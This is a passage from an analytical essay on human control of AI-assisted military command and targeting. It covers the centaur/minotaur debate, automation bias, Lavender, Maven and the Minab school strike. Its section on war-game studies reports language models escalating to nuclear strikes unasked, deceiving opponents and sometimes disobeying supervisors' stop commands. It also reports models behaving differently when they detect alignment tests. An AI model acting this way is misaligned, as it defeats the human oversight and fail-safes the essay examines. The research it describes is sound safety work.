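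Sparrow and Henschke also admit to feeling that putting machines in authority over people treats the machines as more important. They point out that if it is wrong for a machine to send a soldier into danger, it is difficult to explain why a machine may choose which enemy to kill. An army that rejects AI officers but buys autonomous weapons needs an explanation. The special duties it may owe its own soldiers would explain why it should be more careful with their lives, but they would not explain why a machine may kill an enemy.

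Sparrow also raised a practical objection in the debate, asking why anyone would enlist to be "fodder for the machines". He imagined a submarine mechanic who greases the engines and reloads the torpedoes while the onboard computer chooses what to attack. In a later podcast with Paul Lushenko, Henschke said he was particularly interested in what machine command would mean for legitimacy (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*).

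For a society that decides against minotaurs, Sparrow and Henschke suggest building better robots, working out exactly why command by machine is wrong, and considering an international ban. But they see a problem with building better robots, because software good enough to guide one through a ruined building might also be better at commanding troops.

### Where the team ends

Sparrow and Henschke concede that whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on where someone draws its boundary. If an AI leads a squad and a human captain commands the AI, the squad is a minotaur and the company is a centaur. If an AI directed a whole army, an elected government would presumably still choose the army's objectives. An autonomous weapon that selects its own targets can also be part of a minotaur, if the boundary includes the dozens of people who refuel, rearm and repair it.

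The loop terms have the same weakness, and the same remedy helps. "Software picks the house and the squad enters it" is clearer than either label. But the labels do draw attention to the situation of lower ranks, which can be missed from the top of the hierarchy. A private may receive every instruction from a screen even when a minister can truthfully say that people control the war.

### Scharre's answers

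Scharre called the minotaur a compelling image in the debate and didn't deny that machines could come to direct people. His main answer was that armed forces have a choice. His example was facial recognition, which China and the United States use very differently because their laws and societies differ. He said people should hand over tasks where only accuracy matters once machines do them better. For other tasks, armed forces should ask whether a person ought to do them even if a machine could do them well. He described decisions about using force as the essence of the military profession.

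Scharre also expected institutions to slow the change. In the same recording (U.S. Air Force, 2023), he estimated that AI received about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, although a former defence secretary had called AI his top priority. Military identity can also delay new technology. When navies changed from sail to steam, sailors objected that their job was to climb masts, not turn wrenches in an engine room. Scharre thought officers would readily accept software that reacts quickly but hesitate over software that makes strange moves whose value becomes clear only later.

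Sparrow replied that choice means less when an enemy is already winning with AI command. He still firmly opposed any state starting a war because a machine indicates that the time is right.

Scharre's claim that armies have a choice has held up better than his claim that they are slow. The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered faster adoption, and the Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare. Governments made those decisions and could have made others, though Sparrow's point about competition explains why they may feel they have no choice.

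### Language models in war games

The minotaur argument depends on software that can direct people well. Scharre pointed to computer games such as StarCraft II, where AI players control the same units as people and win by processing information and making decisions better. AI players were so quick at moving individual units that developers had to slow them down to make them learn longer-term planning. The games therefore support the minotaur argument most clearly for fast tactical control. Judgement in a crisis is a different skill, and since 2024 researchers have been testing it in language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

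Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a game with eight invented nations, all run by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from disarmament and trade deals to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral one, one with an earlier invasion and one with an earlier cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games.

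They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. These are the results for the neutral scenario, in which nobody had attacked anyone beforehand:

| Model | Average escalation score | Violent non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 |
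| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% | 20.4 |

Even at a rate of 0.21 per cent, GPT-3.5 launched more than one nuclear attack in an average two-week game. The average score can also mislead, because Llama-2-Chat had the lowest score and still used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 scored twice as high and took no violent actions. GPT-4-Base lacked the training that companies use to make their products safer and more obedient. The researchers stress that it doesn't represent products in use, but its results suggest that this training matters a great deal.

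All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated during the games. They also built up their armed forces in every scenario, although the game rewarded disarmament in some ways. In some runs, escalation rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers couldn't predict these jumps. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from scholarly literature that covers how wars escalate more than how they calm down, but they didn't test this.

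Rivera and colleagues had no human players in their game. They cite other war games in which people acted more cautiously, and an earlier study in which heavily computerised games led to nuclear use more often.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams in the same crisis. The models' overall responses resembled the experts' in many respects, but the models could be more aggressive, and their responses changed significantly with details of the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its responses. A staff using such a model to predict an enemy leader's decisions would therefore probably get much the same answer for a cautious leader as for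 a reckless one.

The problem persists in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including two from OpenAI, o1 and o3-mini, that work through a problem at length before answering. Some models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. This is worse for a military force than bad advice, because Scharre's fail-safe depends on the machine stopping when told to.

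Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling more than 300 turns. Both sides made nuclear threats or signals in 95 per cent of the games, though nuclear use was less common. Claude crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games but never started an all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, by the fourth turn of a scenario about a first strike. No model made even a symbolic concession when losing. The models also anticipated their opponents' thinking and deceived them, so incompetence at strategy doesn't easily explain the results. With only 21 games, one or two different outcomes would change the percentages noticeably.

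### What the games cannot show

These studies are good evidence that a general-purpose model can escalate in ways its user didn't ask for, but they don't establish how likely the same model would be to do so in a real headquarters. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn that the wording of their instructions probably affected the results. The language of the instructions may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English, and cites earlier work in which models made different value judgements when prompted in Arabic than in English. It asks whether a language's cultural associations could make a model more restrained.

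Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports this effect in tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If so, a model that looks restrained in a safety test might be less restrained in use, and one that looks reckless in a war game might have treated the scenario as only a game. The explanations that models write for their moves don't settle this, because they may not reflect what produced the moves.

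Most of the games also lack a human comparison group. How to interpret Payne's 86 per cent depends on whether experienced officers in the same scenarios would cross the threshold in, say, 10 per cent of games or 70 per cent. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because human players know that nobody will die.

The games also test a different job from the one Sparrow and Henschke mostly write about. A model that mishandles a nuclear crisis might still be very good at assigning targets to guns, and the Air Force's DASH results suggest that software can draft plans for an air battle quickly and well. The escalation studies are more relevant to Sparrow's firm position on starting wars, which they support. To test command at the levels in between, an army could give the same campaign problem to a staff of officers, to software alone and to officers who must carry out the software's orders.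 It would then need to count how many bad orders the last group noticed and how many of those they carried out anyway.

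## When human approval is real control

A person who must approve a machine's recommendation controls the outcome only if they can notice a bad recommendation and will then refuse it. That depends on five conditions:

- Independent information: the approver can see evidence that didn't come through the machine. A colonel who has only the program's score and its casualty estimate can check that the two are consistent, but not that either is true.
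- Time: the approver has long enough to look at that evidence and act on any doubts. Nine minutes may be plenty for one launcher and is hopeless for forty.
- Competence: the approver knows what a launcher looks like and which mistakes the program tends to make.
- Authority: the approver can refuse or delay without first getting permission from someone else.
- No penalty for refusing: a refusal costs the approver no more than an approval does.

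The legal standard of meaningful human control requires information, time and authority, but the other two conditions matter as much in practice. A commander who sets a daily quota of targets penalises refusal without forbidding it, because an officer can meet the quota by approving every contact but has to explain herself if she refuses thirty.

Armed forces most easily go wrong on independent information, because adding people seems to provide it. If an analyst, a targeting officer and a colonel all rely on the same database entry, their three approvals provide only one check.

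### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias produces errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Students without an automated aid caught 97 per cent of the events that required a response, while students with one caught only 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their gauges were correct.

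*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to targeting. Volunteers briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one picture again without its mark and chose whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. The volunteers were right about 70 per cent of the time before the robot responded and about 50 per cent afterwards. They probably gave way largely because they had only glimpsed the pictures, and an officer with a blurred image has similarly poor evidence.

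The opposite mistake is unwarranted distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn looked for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

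The relationship is a curve, so no single effect size describes it, but its shape matters for training because a short familiarisation course might move soldiers from mild distrust to excessive trust. The participants were members of the public and nobody's life was at stake, so the result doesn't predict how soldiers would behave, but it is a reason to test such courses on them.

There is less evidence about soldiers. Paul Lushenko surveyed senior officers at American war colleges, and in *AI and the future of warfare* (2023) he described a "trust paradox", in which officers supported adopting AI-enabled weapons that they didn't trust. But his survey measured attitudes, and an officer who reports distrusting AI may still approve its 150th recommendation of a night shift. To test this, researchers would have to give serving officers a realistic workload that includes some recommendations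 known to be wrong, and count how many of those they approve. Published trials of that kind seem to be rare.

Acting against a machine's correct information can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the crew acted on that mistake. They seem to have misread the display under stress more than distrusted it.

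### The Patriot losses of 2003

The crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had the authority to hold fire. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men aboard. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The jet's identification signal wasn't working. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them and had very little time to decide whether to fire.

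The crew also had a poor connection to the units that could have told them about returning aircraft, because much of their communications equipment was still in transit. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were not narrowed to the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. Ten days later a battery shot down an American F-18, which the system had tracked as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot.

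In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance and found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Because of this imbalance, even very accurate software would have given mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that it misread only one sortie in a thousand as a missile. That would give 41 false alarms against nine real ones, so a crew that believed every alarm would be wrong more than four times out of five. A crew therefore needs to know how many friendly aircraft are around as well as how accurate the software is.

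### Lavender and the Gospel

Public knowledge of how Israel has used targeting software in Gaza comes from two sources that disagree. The first is soldiers' testimony to journalists. Yuval Abraham (2024), writing for the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call*, interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and at one point had marked as many as 37,000. They said the army had checked a sample, found the ratings about 90 per cent accurate, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

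The Israeli army gives a different account. It says that it doesn't use AI to identify militants and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed fighters. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition.

The two sides are closer on the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The army has said publicly that the system helps it produce targets quickly, and that an analyst makes a separate identification to compare with the machine's recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the machine produced 100 in a day.

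The testimony and the army's account of Lavender could both be partly true, since a written rule may require independent examination while a hurried unit skips it. Several officers described the same practice, which makes their account more credible, but they were anonymous and no outsider has seen the logs needed to confirm or refute it. If the testimony is accurate, the 20-second check was nearly useless, because it only confirmed that the target was a man. That would catch the occasional woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian misidentified by his name or phone.

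### What a careful review costs

As an example based on the officers' figures, suppose a headquarters receives 200 recommendations a day and 10 per cent of them, or 20, are wrong. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors when spending 20 seconds on each recommendation, and 80 per cent when spending ten minutes. These two catch rates are invented.

| | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each |
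|---|---|---|
| Staff time per day | 1.1 hours | 33 hours |
| Errors caught | 6 | 16 |
| Errors approved | 14 | 4 |

The slower review takes 32 more staff hours a day and prevents ten wrong strikes, which is a little over three hours for each strike prevented. Four or five people working eight-hour shifts could do the review. Their pay looks small next to the price of a missile, let alone the lives at risk. At 1,000 recommendations a day, the same review would take 167 hours and 21 people, who would be harder to find, but a large armed force should be able to supply them.

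A headquarters could save time by spending ten minutes only on the recommendations that look risky. If 40 of the 200 involve locations close to civilians and contain half the errors, reviewing those for ten minutes each and the rest for 20 seconds each would take about seven and a half hours. Nine errors would get through instead of four. But the staff would have to know which 40 to review closely, and the database they use to identify them may contain the error.

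The table is also based on the assumption that more time lets a reviewer catch more errors. That is true if she spends the ten minutes on fresh evidence, but she may catch no more than she did in 20 seconds if she spends them rereading the record that caused the program's error.

### Maven and the 2026 war with Iran

The United States used targeting software on a much larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its main system was the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. He said it also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and drafted courses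 of action, including which munitions to use.

Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said his command had built a system able to attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* quotes both him and Hegseth, the defence secretary, who told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions."

Reports differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did alongside Maven. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to The Decoder, Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference may be mostly one of wording, since a busy officer could treat a point of interest as a suggested target.

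Maven's recommendations seem to have needed checking in 2024. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from that year in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then. These figures measure object recognition in images, however, and the worst known mistake of the war had a different cause.

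### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian military compound. Commercial satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff looked at the building again in later years but did not correct that database, so it still listed the building as a military facility when the war began.

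The pace of the campaign made the old entry harder to catch. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing Bloomberg's investigation, reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that the order for such a large assault left less time for final checks. Staff could spend hours preparing a target list in earlier wars, but with Maven they did much of the work in minutes. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the site.

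Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. If both accounts are right, some staff relied on Maven for a check that was not Palantir's responsibility. This is a form of automation bias that no test of Maven's accuracy would have revealed. Palantir later added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the matter said it had already found some.

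Early reports suggested that AI was not the cause. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor reported its sources' view under the headline *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The later account of over-reliance makes the software part of the explanation, but it doesn't really contradict the early reports, because relying too much on software is a human mistake.

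| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Well supported: analysts identified Tomahawk fragments, and a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault |
| US forces used Maven to prepare targets in this war | Established by officials' public statements |
| The 2019 note never reached the targeting database | Reported by anonymous officials who know the inquiry |
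| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Reported by the same kind of source |
| Maven malfunctioned | No public evidence |
| Maven recommended the school as a target | Unclear |
| An AI system decided on the strike by itself | Not established, and contrary to what commanders say |
| What the approving officer saw, and for how long | Not public |

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the school. EconoTimes is a weak source on this and illustrated the article with an AI-generated picture of the ruins. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* is more careful. It describes AI as one part of a human targeting process that worked from an incorrect record, and quotes no evidence that a machine chose the school on its own. Admiral Brad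 Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

Even if Cooper's statement is true, it doesn't show whether anyone had real control. Semafor's account suggests that a reviewer with the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared new satellite images with old ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Whoever approved the strike presumably had the authority to refuse it, but seems to have lacked independent information and probably the time to get it.

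The Pentagon could clear up much of this. The formal investigation began in March, and investigators planned to interview everyone from planners to those who launched the missiles (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general in charge submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. In October officials were planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, and it seems not to have been released by early December.

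A UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime, a finding the White House rejects. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. Under that test, approving a strike without independent information is not automatically unlawful. Whether it is lawful depends partly on how easily the approver could have obtained better information, and in this case pictures of the playground had been on sale for years.

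### Is a late override worth keeping?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that a last-minute human override is the least reliable safeguard in combat. His example is a white van that may carry explosives or a family. Defenders of human approval say that a soldier can read the context, such as how and when the van moves. Santoro replies that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and frightened. Some also object that battles are too novel for any model, but Santoro argues that a single operator under pressure has no obvious advantage in a novel situation either.

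He also points out that every targeting rule trades missed threats against wrongly identified ones. He thinks commanders and lawyers should settle that tradeoff in advance instead of leaving it to whoever is on shift. People would then set the system's limits before use and watch it in action for signs of a general breakdown.

Santoro's case is strong for weapons that allow only seconds. But it assumes an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", and armed forces can often give the operator more. The F-15E crew member over Serbia made a very late override, which worked because his camera had shown him a church steeple. Even a perfectly regular cue can be missing from the machine's data. Proportionality is also a problem for Santoro's advance trade-off. A commander can decide beforehand how much civilian harm to accept for a launcher, but someone still has to find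 out who is in the depot on the day.

People who monitor machines face the boredom that Fitts and colleagues warned about. Even an attentive monitor would probably have missed the Minab error, because one wrong entry among a thousand targets doesn't look like a breakdown.

Both sides can cite Minab as evidence. For Santoro, the decisive failure happened years earlier, when the analyst's note went into the wrong system, and a better link between two databases might have saved the school without anyone having to intervene on the day. His opponents can answer that the designers had years to make that link and didn't, so saving the school depended on the last person to look at the target.

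In *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?* (2022), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic describes how testing can undermine human approval. Armed forces test these systems with the operator included, and if operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, developers change the screen or the training until the operators accept them. In her example, testers distrust a correct identification whenever something resembling a school bus is nearby, so the developers remove the distracting information. That improves the test results, but it could also remove the one detail that would have made an operator stop when there really was a school bus.

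High agreement between operators and software can therefore mean that the software is good or that the operators have stopped deciding. Davidovic concludes that safety is no reason to insist on a human in the loop where a system works as well without one. She also sees no great moral difference between choosing one target and defining a class of targets on equally good evidence. This comparison depends on the evidence being equally good, but evidence about a class is usually older and more general than evidence about the object in front of a camera.

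Ray Ramos, who led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues from experience for keeping a person in the decision. In 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, his snipers and machine-gunners confirmed enemy movement that radio intercepts had led him to expect. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that AI might have helped him by flagging contradictions, but cannot replace human judgement about intent and context in close ground combat.

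Ramos's story arguably supports Santoro more than Ramos would like. He had training, authority and no fear of refusing, but he still made the wrong call because everything he heard pointed to the same conclusion. A source that disagreed would have helped. The example is better evidence for giving the decision-maker a machine that challenges him than for the quality of human judgement under fire. However, Ramos also accepted responsibility at once, which no machine could have done.

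Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough, because the person approving may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the machine (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witness list for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), held by the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three researchers, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir.

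The witnesses thus agreed with much of Santoro's diagnosis, but their complaint suggests a different remedy. If approvals fail because people lack time and information, a commander can slow the pace or supply better evidence. Where neither is possible, as with a missile seconds away, the approval shouldn't count as a safeguard, and protection has to come from limits that people set earlier. Outside air defence, it still makes sense to let an operator stop an attack at any moment, as long as nobody relies on the operator to do so.

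At the same hearing, Joe Chapa, a research fellow at the University of Massachusetts Boston, raised the issue of auditability, or whether anyone can reconstruct afterwards how a decision was made. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an advocate's article, Hehir (2026) reports that when people asked the Pentagon about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine even whether AI had been used.

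## How a human-machine team is built

Building a human-machine team takes roughly eight steps. The builders break the mission into tasks, assign each task, write the commander's intent as limits a machine can follow, design what the operator sees, train people and software together, test the team under jamming and deception, decide what happens when communications fail, and keep records for review. They usually go through the steps more than once. For example, if a test shows that the operator can't keep up, they have to reassign her tasks.

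### Tasks and the data they need

*Beyond Targeting*, a CSET paper by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), uses two case studies to cover the first two steps for American military processes that take a lot of data, coordination and staff. The proposed software doesn't exist yet, so the case studies describe untested designs.

One case is the supply of ammunition to army artillery. The targeting software Maven lets guns fire faster, so they run out of ammunition sooner. Logistics staff have to forecast what each unit will need, collect reports of what it has left, write an order and plan the deliveries. The reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. In the proposed version, software would forecast each unit's needs from the target lists already in Maven, continuously update a draft order and plan routes much as parcel companies do. An officer would review the order and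 decide when to send it.

The other case is the joint air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day of air missions. It takes 72 hours, with some overlap between stages:

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Work for software | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | 72–60 | Outside the study | Translate guidance into priorities |
| Develop and rank targets | 60–36 | Keep one current list that everyone shares | Nominate targets and set priorities |
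| Choose weapons | 48–18, together with allocation | Gather data on aircraft, crews and weapons | Match weapons to targets and plan missions |
| Allocate aircraft | 48–18, together with weapons | Draft the whole schedule in minutes | Review and revise it |
| Write the orders | 18–12 | Generate the documents | Check and approve them |

The 72-hour timeline dates from the Vietnam War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, the American commander, because targets already on file could wait three or four days after they became urgent. The target list closes 36 hours before flying starts, and adding a target after that can require moving aircraft, crews and tankers throughout the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could cut allocation from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including human review.

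They also expect fewer mistakes. Staffs now keep much of the target list in separate spreadsheets and slides, so a planner with an old copy may attack a site that a colleague has since moved to the no-strike list. Similarly, the note about the school at Minab failed to reach the people who needed it. A shared list would pass on both corrections and wrong entries at once.

According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the main obstacle is access to data, not writing the software. Suppose a target requires four cruise missiles of a particular type, and a squadron has two free pilots and two F-35s that can carry two missiles each. A program with only this information would assign them the mission, but the pilots need a qualification for that missile, and the record of who has it may exist only in the squadron's own files. Units hesitate to share such files because outsiders might misread them.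 The defence secretary ordered wider sharing in January 2026, twenty years after a Pentagon review called for much the same thing.

An allocation that looks sensible can fail because the machine lacks one fact, which someone then has to get by telephoning the squadron. The comparison with parcel companies slightly overstates the similarity. Their algorithms solve a similar scheduling problem, but they don't have to plan for attacks on the vans.

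### Writing intent as limits

A machine needs orders in terms it can check, whereas a captain told to "watch the valley and keep clear of the village" can work out most of what the colonel means. If the headquarters in the launcher case sends six drones to search a valley, their orders might give an area, an end time, a minimum height over the village, a list of vehicle types to follow, and a rule to report any vehicle lost for more than two minutes.

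In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to extend mission command to machines, basing human authority on orders that leave the choice of method to the machine. They argue that "control" suggests close supervision, which wastes a machine's autonomy and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

A fictional story illustrates the idea. An uncrewed vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital offers the commander three routes, and he picks one that is partly under cover. He orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The track turns out to be dusty, so the vehicle slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and carries on. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through,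 so it takes the detour without his approval, which he gives partway through.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working properly, and a human driver would probably have done the same. But the 5 per cent limit bound the vehicle only while it could reach the commander, and his order didn't say what to do if he failed to answer. Such orders should separate limits that a machine may exceed when it can't reach anyone, such as a limit on delay on the way to hospital, from limits it may never exceed, such as a ban on firing near the depot.

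The argument also relies too heavily on the story. In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker judged that shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative apply to machines only in part. Hepworth and colleagues change his assessment of all four to "yes", citing their story and recent progress in AI. A fictional vehicle that interprets its orders correctly is no evidence that a real one would. They do accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, and that researchers have neither defined nor measured what a machine "understands" of a shared plan.

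Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose a different approach, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm). In *Losing the Loop* (2026), they call for compulsory human checkpoints whenever an operation reaches a set threshold of escalation, as well as outputs people can understand and logs they can audit. A month later, they shifted the emphasis in *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense. They argue there that approving a strike at the end is too late, because software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, while approving every intermediate step would be too slow. They therefore want people to build their choices into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights.

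They describe this with an analogy from signal processing. A(f) stands for the machine's behaviour, sorted by how quickly each part changes. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part to produce the behaviour that people have authorised. The instruction "stay in the valley" changes slowly, so the weighting preserves it. Swerving around a power line is a fast reaction, which the weighting may allow or weaken depending on the risk.

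This is not yet a method, because the article doesn't explain how to turn an order such as "avoid excessive harm to people in the depot" into a weight. It also uses S(f) to mean the resulting behaviour in the text but supervisory constraints in the diagram. The checkpoints from April are easier to put into practice. A builder could use both, with weights for routine movement and a compulsory stop before anything that might escalate.

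Under both proposals, people make their choices earlier. As with Santoro's advance trade-off, someone must still be able to change the limits on the day, for example if they learn that a shift has just started at the depot.

### What the operator sees

The operator of the six drones needs to see the image, the score, the age of any record about the depot, the limits in force and the time left to decide. Refusing should take no more effort than approving.

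*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes separate displays for two jobs. A "warfighter" supervises the weapons, while an "AI operator" checks whether the model that guides them is working properly. The AI operator's display would show activity inside the model, such as which parts of an image affect its classification. It might reveal, for example, that the model had mislabelled a lorry as a launcher mainly because of a crane behind it. The paper reports no test of whether operators can read these displays quickly enough in combat.

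Written explanations need more caution. CSET warns that language models can make up justifications that match what the user expects, which can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. A fluent explanation of why the vehicle is a launcher shouldn't replace the photograph.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Roboticists estimate this number, called fan-out, with a simple formula:

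fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to check it and give it new instructions. The formula divides neglect time by interaction time, then adds one for the machine the person is dealing with. If each drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 drones. If neglect time falls to 2 minutes, one person can supervise 2 drones.

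One operator can handle at most six drones, because each needs 2 minutes of her time out of every 12. She can keep up with six only if they need her one after another at even intervals. If one drone takes 3 minutes instead of 2, every drone behind it in the queue waits longer, and she has no spare time to catch up. If all six raise an alarm together, the last one waits 10 minutes, by which time the launcher may have gone. She also needs a moment each time she switches to remember what the next drone was doing.

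Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied the control of several drones at once, added waiting time to interaction time in the formula. With an average wait of 3 minutes, fan-out falls to 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3.

The figure also tends to drop when the operator is busiest. Jamming, bad weather or an enemy column can shorten neglect time for every drone at once. If each drone needs 2 minutes of attention after every 2 minutes alone, six drones need 12 minutes of attention in every 4, three times what one person can give. A commander should therefore staff the team for the hardest hour he expects, or arrange beforehand for a second operator to take over some of the drones. Careful judgement about a strike also lowers the figure. If the operator spends ten minutes reviewing each target, she can handle only two drones, even if they can fly alone for ten minutes.

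### Training people and software together

Training should start from a clear account of what the software is for. CSET advises commanders to define a tool's scope and to set the time, place and conditions in which staff may use it, which they can withdraw if conditions change. In one of its examples, a model that finds flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston might do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The user's background also matters. An intelligence officer may spot errors in a language model's summary of reports that a senior commander without that background may miss.

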